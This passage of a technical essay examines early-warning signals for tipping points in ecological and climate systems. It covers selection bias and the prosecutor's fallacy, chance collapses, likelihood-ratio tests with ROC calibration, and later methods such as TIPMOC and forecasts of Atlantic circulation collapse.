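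Researchers usually remove only the steep, one-way fall after the system crosses the threshold. Boettiger and Hastings cut their simulated records at the same point and still found the bias. Cutting earlier would also discard the part of a driven collapse where the real signal is strongest, and it would make the test even less like real monitoring, which has no cutoff.

This is a good argument against any simple rule for trimming records, but analysts can still move the cutoff back in steps and check whether the trend persists. If the system was slowly losing stability, the earlier part of the record should still show a rising trend, though a weaker one, whereas a chance excursion should leave no trend once the cutoff is earlier than its start. The check needs a long record, and a trend that disappears is ambiguous because a real decline in stability may also become detectable only near the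 end.

### Two errors under one name

The title of the 2012 paper covers two mistakes. One is confusing the probability of a signal given a collapse with the probability of a collapse given a signal. Statisticians call this the error of the transposed conditional, and *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2017) equates it with the prosecutor's fallacy.

Financial markets provide a real example of how different the two probabilities can be. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016) found that variability rose before every known crash it examined, but that seven other strong rises were not followed by a crash. A study of only the crashes would have given the indicator a perfect record because it would have left out those seven rises.

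The Collins case is a good comparison for this mistake. Boettiger and Hastings apply it to the collapse, not the signal. In their version, a system is "guilty" if some slow process is driving it over a tipping point and "innocent" if it is stable. An innocent system is very unlikely to collapse in any given period. But in a historical record that covers many innocent systems, a collapse does not show that the system was probably guilty, just as a rare description does not single out one couple in a large city.

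Selecting on the outcome is a separate mistake from swapping two probabilities. When researchers keep only the stable systems that collapsed, they change the proportion of stable systems in their sample that show the signal. Someone who applies Bayes' theorem correctly will still get the wrong answer if they take the false positive rate from systems that did not collapse and use it for one that did.

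The courtroom comparison is much weaker here, because whatever puts an innocent man on trial does not change his blood type. A closer parallel would be a detective who believes that nervousness is a sign of guilt and tests the idea on people under arrest. Arrest makes innocent people nervous too, so the detective would find nervousness in a far larger share of innocent people than a survey of the general public would. The detective could make this mistake without confusing the two conditional probabilities, and correcting one error would not correct the other.

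### An invented archive

An invented example shows the effect of each error. Of 10,050 monitored systems, 50 are deteriorating and 10,000 are stable. All 50 deteriorating systems collapse, and 100 of the stable ones collapse by chance.

| Type of system | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating, collapses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Stable, collapses by chance | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Stable, never collapses | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
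| All systems | 1,070 | 8,980 | 10,050 |

A researcher who looks only at collapses has 150 records and finds the signal in 80 of them, an apparent success rate of 53%. Half of those 80 records come from systems that were not deteriorating.

A manager who receives an alarm knows only that the system is one of the 1,070 with a signal. Of these, only 40, or 3.7%, are deteriorating, and 80, or 7.5%, will collapse, including those that collapse by chance. A manager who read the researcher's 53% as the chance that an alarm comes before a collapse would overestimate that chance sevenfold. The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability that a system is deteriorating from 0.5% to 3.7%, but more than nine alarms in ten would be false.

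The two rows of stable systems show the effect of selecting on the outcome. The signal appears in 10% of those that never collapse and 40% of those that collapse by chance. If the rate were 10% in both groups, only 10 of the 100 chance collapses would have come after a signal, and the researcher's success rate would have been 50 out of 150, or 33%.

The manager would barely notice this change, because 40 of 1,040 alarms, or 3.8%, would then come from deteriorating systems. Chance collapses are too rare to affect the total much. In this archive, almost all the forecasting error comes from confusing the probability of an alarm given a collapse with the probability of a collapse given an alarm.

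Selection on the outcome causes errors when a researcher tries to explain a past collapse. Deterioration drove 50 of the 150 collapses, so before looking for a signal, the researcher should put the probability that it drove any one of them at one in three. The signal appeared in 40 of those 50. If the 100 chance collapses showed it at the ordinary 10% rate, they would add 10 more, and finding a signal would raise the probability to 80% (40 of 50). At their actual rate of 40%, they add 40, and the probability rises only to 50% (40 of 80). A researcher who estimated the false positive rate from systems that survived would therefore be far too confident that deterioration drove the collapse.

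Dakos and colleagues made this kind of inference when they took rising autocorrelation as evidence that the ancient climate shifts were tipping points. How much the bias weakens their conclusion depends on how many such shifts happen by chance and how often a signal precedes those chance shifts. The simulations cannot show how many shifts happen by chance, because they were designed so that every collapse does. They also do not directly estimate how often a signal precedes chance shifts in the real climate, where the speed of recovery and the spacing of the data differ from record to record.

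Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with replicates, which they say avoid the problem entirely. An experimenter can push some populations towards a fold, leave others alone and analyse all of them, whether or not they collapse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also consider comparisons across replicate systems stronger evidence than observational records alone. But replicates avoid the problem only if the analysis includes the populations that survive. An experimenter who ran a hundred populations and analysed only those that crashed would have the same problem as the researcher with 150 collapses.

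## Whether the pattern before a chance collapse is itself a warning

Boettiger and Hastings warned that the rise in variance and autocorrelation before chance collapses could mislead researchers who study old records. Researchers had generally assumed that nobody could forecast a chance transition, but the ecologist John Drake argued in a 2013 comment, *Early warning signals of stochastic switching*, that this rise might be useful. Boettiger and Hastings published a reply the same year.

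### The view that chance transitions give no notice

In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) simulated a system with two stable states, in which a parameter μ controls the shape of the stability landscape. In one run, μ moved steadily towards a fold bifurcation over 900 time units, and both variance and autocorrelation rose before the system jumped to the other state. In the other run, μ stayed constant and the noise was stronger. They waited until the system jumped by chance, then examined the 900 time units before the jump and found that neither indicator had risen.

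This seems to contradict the 2012 simulations, in which both indicators tended to rise before chance collapses. The length of the window probably explains the difference. Ditlevsen and Johnsen used a window of 100 time units, but a small deviation in their system shrinks by about two-thirds in half a time unit, and the final excursion should last only a few units. It would enter only the last few of some 800 window positions, too few to create a trend.

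They then applied the same analysis to the abrupt warmings of Greenland during the last ice age, using a high-resolution ice core. No warming followed a significant rise in the two indicators. They concluded that internal fluctuations had caused the warmings, and that such jumps "will not be predictable until they actually are about to happen". As further support, they noted that the waiting times between warmings fit an exponential distribution, as they would if a jump were equally likely every year. In a review of climate tipping points, Lenton (2011) likewise said that warnings precede bifurcations but not purely noise-induced transitions.

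The ice-core argument is weaker than the simulation. A missing signal points to chance only if the method would have detected a signal before a driven transition, and Ditlevsen and Johnsen themselves say a significant rise in autocorrelation is difficult to detect. Cimatoribus and colleagues argued in 2013 that the same warmings do show warning signals. Boettiger noted the disagreement in his online notebook and asked whether the warmings were chance transitions. Researchers who classify a transition as chance because they found no signal before it cannot then use it as evidence that chance transitions have no signals.

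Simulations avoid this circularity, because the researcher decides whether conditions change. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports simulations of chance switching under strong, constant noise. These produced no consistent signals, although weak or moderate ones sometimes appeared.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen also proposed accepting a warning only if variance and autocorrelation rise together. This stricter rule does not guard against a chance excursion, which raises both.

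### Drake's proposal and the reply

According to Boettiger and Hastings, Drake argued that forecasters could use the bias the two had found to predict purely chance transitions. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a high Kendall's tau is more common just before a chance collapse than at other times, then by Bayes' theorem a high tau raises the probability that a collapse is coming, but by how much is still an open question.

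Boettiger and Hastings called this reading of their results "too generous". Their 2012 simulations compared collapses with a random sample of runs, in which large excursions that end in recovery are rare. If those excursions look the same as the ones that end in collapse, the pattern indicates an excursion rather than a transition. In *Collected notes from past few days*, Boettiger (2013) writes that two ways to check this came out of a discussion with "John", presumably Drake. Boettiger described them as tests that could support or refute the claim that the apparent slowing down was an artifact.

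One test used the same simulated population as before, with stable numbers near 504 and a threshold at 250. Boettiger and Hastings generated 20,000 runs and kept every one in which the population fell to 250 or below, whether or not it then died out.

The other test used the linear model, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which has only one stable state, so a transition to another is impossible. With a recovery rate α of 5 and disturbances of strength σ = 3.5, its state X fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The test included only runs in which X reached −4, about 3.6 standard deviations from its resting point, and used the 1,500 observations before that moment.

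In both models, the taus for variance and autocorrelation were skewed towards positive values. The pattern therefore does not depend on a transition, or even on the existence of a second state.

The population test selected runs that reached 250, which is the threshold itself. The model's birth and death rates imply that about 57% of populations that reach 250 go on to die out, so more than half of the selected runs were probably collapses rather than excursions. This does not spoil the result, because births and deaths in the model depend only on the current population, and two populations at 250 therefore have the same prospects however they got there. The records leading up to 250 must then look the same, on average, in the runs that recovered and the runs that did not, so no statistic computed from those records could tell them apart.

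The linear test shows that the pattern can appear where no transition is possible, so the pattern does not prove that one is coming. But the test does not measure how often the pattern precedes a collapse in systems that do have a second state, which are the systems Drake's proposal is about. Still, managers often do not know whether their system has a second state, so false alarms like those in the linear model are a realistic risk for them.

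The settings also made a strong effect more likely, because the final excursion from zero to −4 fills roughly half of the record. The excursion takes about 0.4 time units on average, and the 1,500 observations cover only 0.75.

### Why the wait is long and the excursion short

Boettiger and Hastings explain the pattern with large deviation theory, which predicts a long wait and a short excursion. *A Clever Derivation On Realized Escape Times* (Boettiger, 2013) works through the mathematics for the linear model, with α set to 1 so that time is measured in return times.

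The return is the simplest part. Without noise, a system that starts at distance L follows X = L·exp(−t), and it comes within σ of its resting point after a time

t = log(L/σ)

The wait for the noise to carry the system out to L is another matter. Let T(x) be the average time until a system now at x first reaches L or −L. It satisfies

(σ²/2)T″ − xT′ = −1, with T(L) = T(−L) = 0

The first term describes the effect of the noise and the second the effect of the pull. The −1 is there because the expected remaining wait falls by one unit for each unit of time that passes. For a system that starts at its resting point, the solution is

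T(0) = (2/σ²) ∫₀ᴸ exp(x²/σ²) [∫₀ˣ exp(−y²/σ²) dy] dx

which grows roughly like exp(L²/σ²). Without the pull, the equation would give a wait of only L²/σ². The difference is enormous even at moderate distances.

| Distance L | Average wait without a pull | Average wait with the pull | Return time without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 27 | 0.7 |
| 3σ | 9 | About 2,560 | 1.1 |
| 4σ | 16 | About 2 million | 1.4 |

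To find how long the successful excursion takes, the mathematician Donald Ludwig considered only the paths that start near the resting point and reach L without crossing the resting point again. Their average duration is of the same order as the return time, log(L/σ), so almost all of the long wait consists of ordinary fluctuations and excursions that don't reach L.

The successful excursion looks as though some force were pulling the system outwards. Boettiger and Hastings mention that this has misled people before, and cite an example from evolution. Fossil species often stay much the same for a long time and then change rapidly. Russell Lande showed in 1985 that small random steps could produce this pattern without any external event.

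Boettiger (2013), in *Empirical Demonstration Of That Clever Derivation*, points out that the single most likely path to a small population is an unbroken series of deaths, but vastly more paths include some births, so a typical collapse, even a quick one, includes many births. In the simulated population, a fall from 450 to 275 over ten time units involves roughly 7,400 births and deaths, and only about 51% of them need to be deaths. Boettiger counted more downward than upward steps in his own sample runs, but the imbalance was smaller than he had expected. Someone watching the collapse as it happened would have little to distinguish it from an ordinary temporary decline.

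In 2009, Drake and Blaine Griffen tested whether laboratory populations take as long, on average, to decline through a range of sizes as to grow through it. Boettiger and Hastings cite this work as an empirical demonstration of rapid excursions. Boettiger was more careful in his notebook. He thought the theory implied only that the two times increase in a similar way, and he noted that part of the data had not confirmed the prediction that they are equal.

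### How much notice an excursion gives

A forecaster needs to know how likely the system is to collapse from its current state and how much time is left. The committor function gives the probability that a system will reach one region before another from its current state. *Data-driven methods to estimate the committor function in conceptual ocean models* (2023) uses it for the probability that the Atlantic overturning circulation, in a simple model, shuts down before it returns to its normal state.

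We can calculate the same quantity for the simulated population from its birth and death rates. For the last column below, we assume that a fall takes as long as the average pull would take to reverse it.

| Current population | Chance of dying out before recovering to 504 | Time for a collapsing population to fall to 275 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | About 1 in 19,000 | About 10 |
| 400 | About 1 in 3,200 | About 7 |
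| 350 | About 1 in 250 | 4 or 5 |
| 300 | About 1 in 14 | About 2 |

Drake is right that the risk rises. The 2012 simulations imply that a population has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of collapsing in an average stretch of ten time units. That chance is about 12 times as high at 400 and more than 2,000 times as high at 300.

But the alarms that leave the most time are nearly all false. A manager who reacted every time the population fell to 400 would react about 3,200 times for each collapse. Waiting until the population fell to 300 would reduce this to about 14 reactions per collapse, but would leave only two time units before the population was close to the threshold.

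Whether this is enough notice depends on the system. Boettiger and Hastings concede that an excursion that is fast compared with the system's own dynamics may not be fast for a manager. In the simulated population, a small deviation shrinks by two-thirds in almost four time units. If that takes 20 years in a real population, two time units are about 11 years, and if it takes two weeks, they are about one week.

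Whether to act on a warning also depends on the cost of acting, and Boettiger and Hastings agree that the problem calls for decision theory. Suppose the population is a fish stock, and suspending the harvest at 300 would always save it. Suspension would then be worthwhile if a collapse cost more than about 14 times as much as an unnecessary suspension, a condition that a short closure could easily meet. For suspension at 400 to be worthwhile, a collapse would have to cost more than 3,200 times as much. A warning at 300 could therefore be worth having even though it is wrong 13 times out of 14, which is a point in favour of Drake's idea.

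This warning is a problem for Drake because it comes from the population's size, not its variance or autocorrelation. *Data-driven methods to estimate the committor function in conceptual ocean models* makes the general point that, when the forcing and the noise are fixed, each state of the system has its own committor value. In the simulated population, a manager who knows the count and the birth and death rates already knows the chance of collapse. Adding Kendall's tau cannot improve the forecast and can even delay it, since the moving window has to fill with unusual values before the indicator rises much.

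Variance and autocorrelation might still add information to the latest count where managers know less. Counts of wild populations contain errors, and a series of them may reveal an excursion more clearly than the latest count does. A single count may also leave out something important, such as the population's age structure. And a manager without a model cannot say how likely collapse is at a count of 300. Neither test in the reply examined these cases.

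Jacques-Dumas, Dijkstra and Kuehn (2024), in *Resilience of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, show how to forecast a collapse more directly. They divide the path to collapse into levels and estimate, at each one, the probability that the circulation returns to normal before reaching the next level and the average time it takes to get there. Because collapses are rare, their algorithm repeatedly discards the simulated paths that progress least and replaces them with branches of the more advanced ones. Like Boettiger and Hastings, they note that a system that has to climb a steep barrier will very probably turn back, but a path that does get over the barrier will probably do so quickly.

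Their framework also covers changing conditions, where the chance of collapse depends on the date as well as the system's state. But it requires a model that can simulate collapses, and researchers had hoped early-warning signals would make such a model unnecessary.

Rising variance can be a real warning of a jump caused by noise if the noise is growing. Ditlevsen and Johnsen describe a future climate in which short-term fluctuations become stronger while the landscape stays the same. A jump would then become more likely as the variance rose. This is not strictly a chance transition, because the strength of the noise is changing, and a forecaster would be detecting that change.

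Simulations could settle most of the dispute over strictly constant conditions. Researchers would need to follow every run forward, including those that never collapse, raise an alarm whenever tau passes a fixed threshold, and record how many alarms are followed by a collapse and how much notice each one gives. They would also need to compare these alarms with simpler ones based on the latest count, with realistic measurement errors in both. Drake's proposal would have practical value if the tau alarms gave more notice for the same number of false alarms. The histograms in the reply cannot show whether they do, because Boettiger and Hastings selected runs that had already reached a large deviation and examined the observations before it.

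## Likelihood-based tests as a remedy

Kendall's tau is a weak indicator even without selection bias. A few months before their paper on the prosecutor's fallacy, Boettiger and Hastings proposed a replacement in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. The analyst fits two models to the whole record, one of a stable system and one of a system that is slowly losing stability, and compares how probable the data are under each. The analyst then uses simulations to estimate how often this comparison would be wrong for a record of that length and quality.

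Boettiger (2012), in *Limits to the detection of early warning signals*, traces part of the motivation for likelihood-based tests to the appendices of the 2008 climate study, in which tau took almost any value in its range under the null models. The alternative came from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem showing that when someone has to choose between two fully specified hypotheses, no test catches more true cases at a given false positive rate than one based on the likelihood ratio. A likelihood requires a model, which Boettiger and Hastings saw as an advantage. Researchers who compute the variance in a moving window also make assumptions, such as that the system has a fold and that it hardly changes within each window, but these are easy to overlook.

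### The test step by step

The model of a stable system is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process again, now with a resting level θ:

dX = λ(θ − X) dt + σ dB

In the model of a declining system, the recovery rate is 2√r, as in the simplest equation with a fold, and r falls in a straight line:

dX = 2√r_t × (φ_t − X) dt + σ√φ_t dB

r_t = r₀ − mt

Here φ_t = √r_t + θ is the stable state at time t, and m is how fast conditions deteriorate. If m is zero, stability stays constant. The disturbances grow with the square root of the stable state, as disturbances from random births and deaths would. For outside disturbances such as weather, an analyst could drop that square root.

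Both models are linear approximations around the stable state. Boettiger (2010), in *Further treatment of the limiting models*, also tried to fit the full nonlinear equation but saw little reason to expect a better result. A system that has not yet collapsed stays near its stable state, so its record contains little information about how it behaves farther away. For the same reason, the test may not distinguish a fold from a transcritical bifurcation, where recovery also slows beforehand but the state loses its stability without disappearing.

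Each model gives a normal distribution for every observation, based on the observation before it. In the stable model, this distribution has

mean = θ + (previous value − θ) × exp(−λΔt)

variance = σ²/(2λ) × [1 − exp(−2λΔt)]

Suppose a population has a resting level of 100, a recovery rate of 0.5 and σ = 10, and now stands at 120. One time unit later, the predicted value is about 112, with a standard deviation of 8. A count of 115 would be unremarkable, but 135 would be very improbable. The analyst calculates the probability density of each observation given the previous one and adds up the logarithms over the whole record. A computer then searches for the parameter values that maximize this total. The method needs no moving window, and the observations can be unevenly spaced because the formula includes the time between them, Δt.

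The comparison uses the statistic

δ = 2 × (log L₁ − log L₀)

where L₀ and L₁ are the highest likelihoods that the stable and declining models can reach. If δ is 6, the data are e³, or about 20, times more probable under the best declining model than under the best stable one. This number overstates the evidence. The declining model contains the stable one as the special case m = 0, so it always fits at least as well, and even a perfectly stable system will produce a positive δ.

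To find out how large δ has to be, the analyst generates 500 artificial records from the fitted stable model and 500 from the fitted declining model, then refits both models to each record. This gives two distributions of δ, one for stable systems and one for declining systems.

For a false positive rate of 5%, the alarm threshold is the value that only 25 of the 500 stable records exceed. The share of declining records above that threshold is the detection rate. Calculating both rates at every threshold gives the ROC curve. If the distributions for stable and declining records overlap heavily, the record is too short or too noisy to show whether the system is stable or declining.

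### Why they rejected simpler tests

Statisticians often compare models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model for each parameter. The declining model has one more parameter than the stable one, so AIC favours it whenever δ exceeds 2. Standard theory implies that, for long records, this would happen in about 16% of stable systems.

Boettiger and Hastings object that information criteria such as AIC were designed for a different purpose, which is to find an adequate description without too many parameters. A criterion used alone also doesn't give the chance of a false alarm or of missing a real decline, or show how much data would be enough. This objection applies more to the fixed cutoff than to the criterion. The difference in AIC between these two models is δ − 2, so calibrating it by simulation would give the same ROC curve as δ.

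Their more basic objection to the textbook test for Kendall's tau is that overlapping windows are not independent. Shuffling the observations to create a null model doesn't solve the problem, because it destroys the autocorrelation that a stable system would have anyway.

They were also wary of significance tests in general. By convention, researchers fix the false positive rate at 5% and accept whatever detection rate results. A manager who follows this convention could end up risking a missed catastrophe to avoid a false alarm. An ROC curve shows the detection rate at every false positive rate, so the manager can choose between those risks.

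### The factor of two and the sign of m

The preprint gives the recovery rate as √r in the equation for the declining model but as 2√r in the equations for computing the likelihood. The correct rate is 2√r, which follows from the fold equation. Boettiger's 2010 derivation and the researchers' published code, *Linearized Saddle-Node (LSN) Model* (2019), also use 2√r.

The preprint and the code both appear to be missing a second factor of two. When deviations shrink at the rate λ, their variance should shrink at 2λ, which here is 4√r, but both use 2√r. The formula for the stable model is correct.

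If r is constant and the observations are evenly spaced, a different value of σ compensates for the error, but if r is falling, the variance rises too slowly. With observations one time unit apart and disturbances of constant strength, a fall in λ from 1 to 0.25 should quadruple the variance, but the coded formula only roughly triples it. If the artificial records came from the same formula, the published error rates are consistent with the fitted model but apply to a system slightly different from the one in the theory.

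The two 2012 papers also use opposite signs for m. In the *Interface* paper, r_t = r₀ − mt, so a positive m means the system is approaching the fold. In the paper on the prosecutor's fallacy and in the code, m is negative for a system approaching the fold. The sign matters because δ is also large for a system that is gaining stability, so an analyst has to check which way the fitted r is moving.

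### Results on three records

Boettiger and Hastings applied the test to three records. The first came from a simulation of the population in their work on chance collapses, this time with a steadily rising death rate. The second came from an experiment by Drake and Griffen, who kept *Daphnia*, or water fleas, in a chemostat (a vessel with a controlled inflow) and drove the population towards a crash. The third was the Antarctic ice-core record of the end of the third-last ice age.

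They also computed Kendall's tau for the variance and autocorrelation of records simulated from the same fitted models, so the methods can be compared directly.

| Record | Observations | δ | Detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Detected at 5% false alarms: likelihood | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 40 | 5.1 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
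| Chemostat | 16 | 6.0 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 83.9 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Variance performed very badly. In the chemostat row, an alarm is equally common in stable and declining systems, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not help distinguish them. Tau values for both stable and declining records spanned almost the whole range. One simulated stable system had a tau of 0.7 for autocorrelation by chance.

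The likelihood test did much better at low false alarm rates but was still far from reliable on the two short records. With 16 observations, it missed two-thirds of the declining systems. It had no advantage over variance when set to catch 90% of the declining systems in the simulation row, where it gave false alarms in 55% of stable systems, against 49% for variance. Each figure comes from only 500 records, so the difference could be sampling error.

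All three values of δ are above 2, so AIC would have favoured the declining model each time and would not have shown that the error rates were so different.

The likelihood test's perfect score on the ice core calls for more caution. Making no errors in 500 records is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, which is still excellent. But such a low rate is strange because the ice core was one of the weaker records in the 2008 study. It is also strange that variance does no better than chance on artificial records that the likelihood test never confuses.

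The way the model treats disturbances may be part of the explanation. At a given r, its variance should be

(σ²/4) × (1 + θ/√r)

For a population of several hundred, θ is large and the variance rises steeply as r falls. Boettiger and Hastings removed the trend from the ice-core record, which centres the deviations on zero and pushes θ towards zero. The variance then hardly changes as r falls, but the strength of the disturbances becomes very sensitive to small changes in r. The enormous δ could therefore partly reflect changing disturbances rather than slower recovery. Refitting the model without the square root would be a simple check, and that version is arguably a better choice for climate data.

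They also interpolated the ice-core data to match the 2008 analysis, although their own method can handle uneven spacing and they warn that interpolation adds artificial autocorrelation. If the original spacing varies along the core, so will the artificial autocorrelation, and this could look like a change in stability in the test results.

Boettiger and Hastings describe the simulated population as forced through a bifurcation, but with the settings in the preprint, the death parameter a rises only from 100 to 145 over the 500 time units, short of the fold at about 202. The stable population would fall from 730 to about 614, while the recovery rate would fall only from 0.41 to 0.36. Unless the settings contain a misprint, the fall in population is much easier to see than the loss of stability.

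Only the declining model allows the stable state to fall, so a steady downward trend can count as evidence for that model even if recovery has not slowed at all. Boettiger and Hastings removed the trend only from the ice-core data.

### The chance collapses

The most important case for the selection argument is a stable system that collapsed by chance. In the paper on the prosecutor's fallacy, Boettiger and Hastings applied the likelihood method to the same 266 chance collapses that had biased the taus for variance and autocorrelation, and none gave an estimate of m different from zero. This is encouraging, but they cautioned that the method is not immune to the bias.

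The caution is justified because, during the final excursion, the population keeps moving away from its stable state despite the pull back toward it. In the likelihood analysis, these steps resemble weaker recovery near the end of the record. The excursion probably has less influence here than on a moving window because the analysis uses every step in the record, and most of the 500 observations come from ordinary fluctuations. It would have more influence in a shorter record.

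The test may also have produced too few false alarms. A 5% false positive rate should give about 13 in 266 stable records, even without selection bias, but the test gave none. This suggests that the criterion was much stricter than 5% or that the estimates hardly moved. The researchers' fitting routine, *stability model fitting*, starts its search at m = 0, so a search that stopped too early would also report no change. Running the same test on 266 driven collapses with the same length and sampling could rule this out. If it detected most of them, the lack of false alarms on the chance collapses would be strong evidence in its favour.

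The likelihood method also found no warning in the first trial in Boettiger's notebook, but the sampling was too coarse for tau to show the bias either.

The published error rates do not correct for selection, because the 500 stable records, like the artificial records in the 2008 study, are ordinary stretches that do not end in a collapse. To test a historical record chosen because it ended in a collapse, the analyst would need to simulate records from a stable model with two states and keep only those that collapsed.

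### What the error rates take for granted

Boettiger and Hastings claim only that one model may be a better approximation than the other, not that either is true. They call their analysis a "best-case scenario" because it assumes a fold and a gradual approach to it. For the simulated error rates to be correct, a stable system must also behave roughly like the fitted stable model, and a deteriorating one roughly like the fitted declining model.

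If both models are wrong, the analyst may still get a large δ and a very low estimated error rate. For example, neither model describes a lake whose stability is constant but whose weather becomes rougher. The declining model can partly reproduce the resulting rise in variance and the stable model can't, so the comparison may well favour decline. The analyst would not detect the mistake from the 500 stable records, because the weather in them never changes.

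Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify whole classes of systems that always show early-warning signals although they have no critical transition. Layritz, Pavlyukevich and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signs of critical transitions*, show that the theory behind rising variance and autocorrelation does not hold when disturbances have heavy tails, with extreme shocks far more common than under a normal distribution. They propose an indicator based on the width of the distribution, which works for both normal and heavy-tailed disturbances. The likelihood test also assumes normal disturbances, so a few extreme shocks late in a record could look like a loss of stability.

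Boettiger and Hastings cite their simulated population as evidence that the test tolerates some violations of its assumptions, since the population's dynamics are curved and its noise comes from individual births and deaths. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they ran the population model only once for this test. The 1,000 records behind the error rates came from the two linear models fitted to that run. A proper test of robustness would use many runs of the population model itself, half with constant conditions and half with worsening ones.

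Boettiger and Hastings selected the real records in a way they would soon criticise in other people's work. They chose the *Daphnia* population from an experiment with several populations because its variance had risen, and they took the ice-core record from the 2008 study, in which every record ends in a shift. A population picked for its rising variance tends to give an exaggerated estimate of m. The artificial declining records then deteriorate too quickly and are too easy to detect, so the 34% detection rate for the chemostat is probably too high for a typical population in the same experiment.

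The ROC curves are still a fair way to compare two indicators on the same artificial data, but they do not show how the test performs on real systems that were stable. The *Daphnia* experiment included control populations, and running the test on those would have given a direct but small check on its false positive rate.

### Later methods

*Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions: A Generalized Modeling Approach* (Lade and Gross, 2012) presents another model-based method, which uses what is known about a system's structure, such as which species eats which, without specifying every equation. Lade and Gross demonstrate the method on several examples, including a published fisheries model, and argue that the added knowledge may reduce the amount of data required. This could help with short records, but showing that a warning appears in a model with a transition does not establish the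 method's false positive rate.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, Brock and Carpenter assume much less. They estimate the pull on the system and the strength of its random disturbances separately, without choosing a formula for either. This should help distinguish a loss of stability from a change in the noise. They use "noise-induced transition" to mean one in which the strength of the noise changes critically, so the method does not address chance collapses under constant noise. In their simulations, the indicators generally rose before a transition but also became much more uncertain as it approached.

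*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, the main methods comparison of that year, used two simulated series, both typical of systems undergoing a transition. It could show which methods gave a warning, but not how often they would give one in a system that was not approaching a transition.

Some later work uses likelihoods to predict when a collapse will happen. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) fitted a model of an approaching fold to a record of the Atlantic circulation. In the best fit, the decline starts in 1927 and the collapse comes in 2069, with a 95% confidence interval from 2034 to 2128. The interval comes from simulating 1,000 series from the fitted model and estimating the tipping time again for each one.

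This resembles half of the procedure Boettiger and Hastings used. All 1,000 series come from a model that is heading for a collapse, so the interval expresses uncertainty about when the circulation will collapse if the model is right. It does not measure how often the same method would predict a date for a circulation that was not going to collapse. The researchers checked that the residuals, the differences between the data and the model's predictions, looked normally distributed. This is a useful test of fit, but several models that predict very different futures could pass it.

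Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line as conditions worsen, so an analyst can estimate the tipping time by extending that line to zero. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) finds that extrapolating trends in variance or autocorrelation in this way leads to large uncertainties and biases.

The most recent method here was tested on systems without a transition. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, introduces TIPMOC, which looks at the shape of the rise in variance. As a control parameter u approaches a bifurcation at u_c, theory predicts that the variance will follow

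V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

with γ = 1/2 for a fold and γ = 1 for several other bifurcations. The curve gets steeper and steeper, whereas a harmless rise might follow a straight line. TIPMOC takes 100 observations at each value of u and computes their variance. From the eighth value on, it fits both the curve and a straight line, then compares them with a version of AIC corrected for small samples. It raises an alarm when the curve wins by at least 10 points three times in a row.

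Masuda ran 100 simulations of each system. These are the results for evenly spaced values of u:

| System | Bifurcation | Mean Kendall's tau | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double well | Fold | 0.78 | 100% |
| Over-harvested resource | Fold | 0.68 | 99% |
| Resource with linear grazing | Transcritical | 0.79 | 96% |
| Consumer and resource | Hopf (start of oscillations) | 0.74 | 100% |
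| Network of 100 species | First species collapses | 0.81 | 99% |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with rising variance | None | 0.87 | 0% |
| Over-harvested resource, smaller capacity | None | 0.43 | 0% |

The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck system has the highest mean tau in the table even though it cannot tip, but TIPMOC never raised an alarm for it. In two harder versions of the double well, both with unevenly spaced values of u and one also with correlated noise, TIPMOC still detected 93% and 99% of the approaching folds.

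Although TIPMOC relies on an information criterion, Masuda answers part of Boettiger and Hastings's objection by measuring how often the fixed cutoff fails. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 3%. But this rate applies to the simulated systems and does not give the error rate for a new record.

The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck test was also easy, because the variance rises linearly, and a linear rise is the alternative that TIPMOC compares with the curve. If the strength of the disturbances rose linearly, the variance would rise with the square of that strength and curve upwards without any bifurcation. TIPMOC might well raise a false alarm in this case, which Masuda did not test.

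Neither of the two safe systems has a second state to fall into, so the tests include no chance collapses under constant conditions. The simulations also restart the system near its stable state at every value of u and discard the first ten time units, so an excursion is unlikely to carry over from one value to the next. A real record is continuous, and a single excursion could raise several neighbouring variances and produce the steepening curve that TIPMOC tests for.

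Its forecasts of the tipping point were less reliable than its alarms. Depending on the system, 21% to 91% of the forecasts were off by no more than 10% of the distance from the starting point to the true tipping point. Forecasts that came with early alarms tended to place the tipping point too close.

TIPMOC needs up to 50 values of u with 100 observations each, or 5,000 observations, compared with 16 for the *Daphnia* population. Masuda notes that related methods have used 250 to 2,000 observations for each condition. Several of these are by Heßler and Kamps, who applied one to data from the 1996 blackout in the western United States, another record known to end in failure. Masuda did not apply TIPMOC to real data, because there is still little experimental evidence that variance near a tipping point rises along the predicted curve.

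## From a signal to the probability of collapse

The probability of collapse after an alarm depends on how common declining systems are, as well as on the test's error rates. On Boettiger and Hastings's simulated record, the likelihood test detected 61% of declining systems at a 5% false positive rate, so an alarm had a likelihood ratio of about 12. An alarm then makes decline 92% likely if half of all such systems are declining, but 11% likely if only one in a hundred is.

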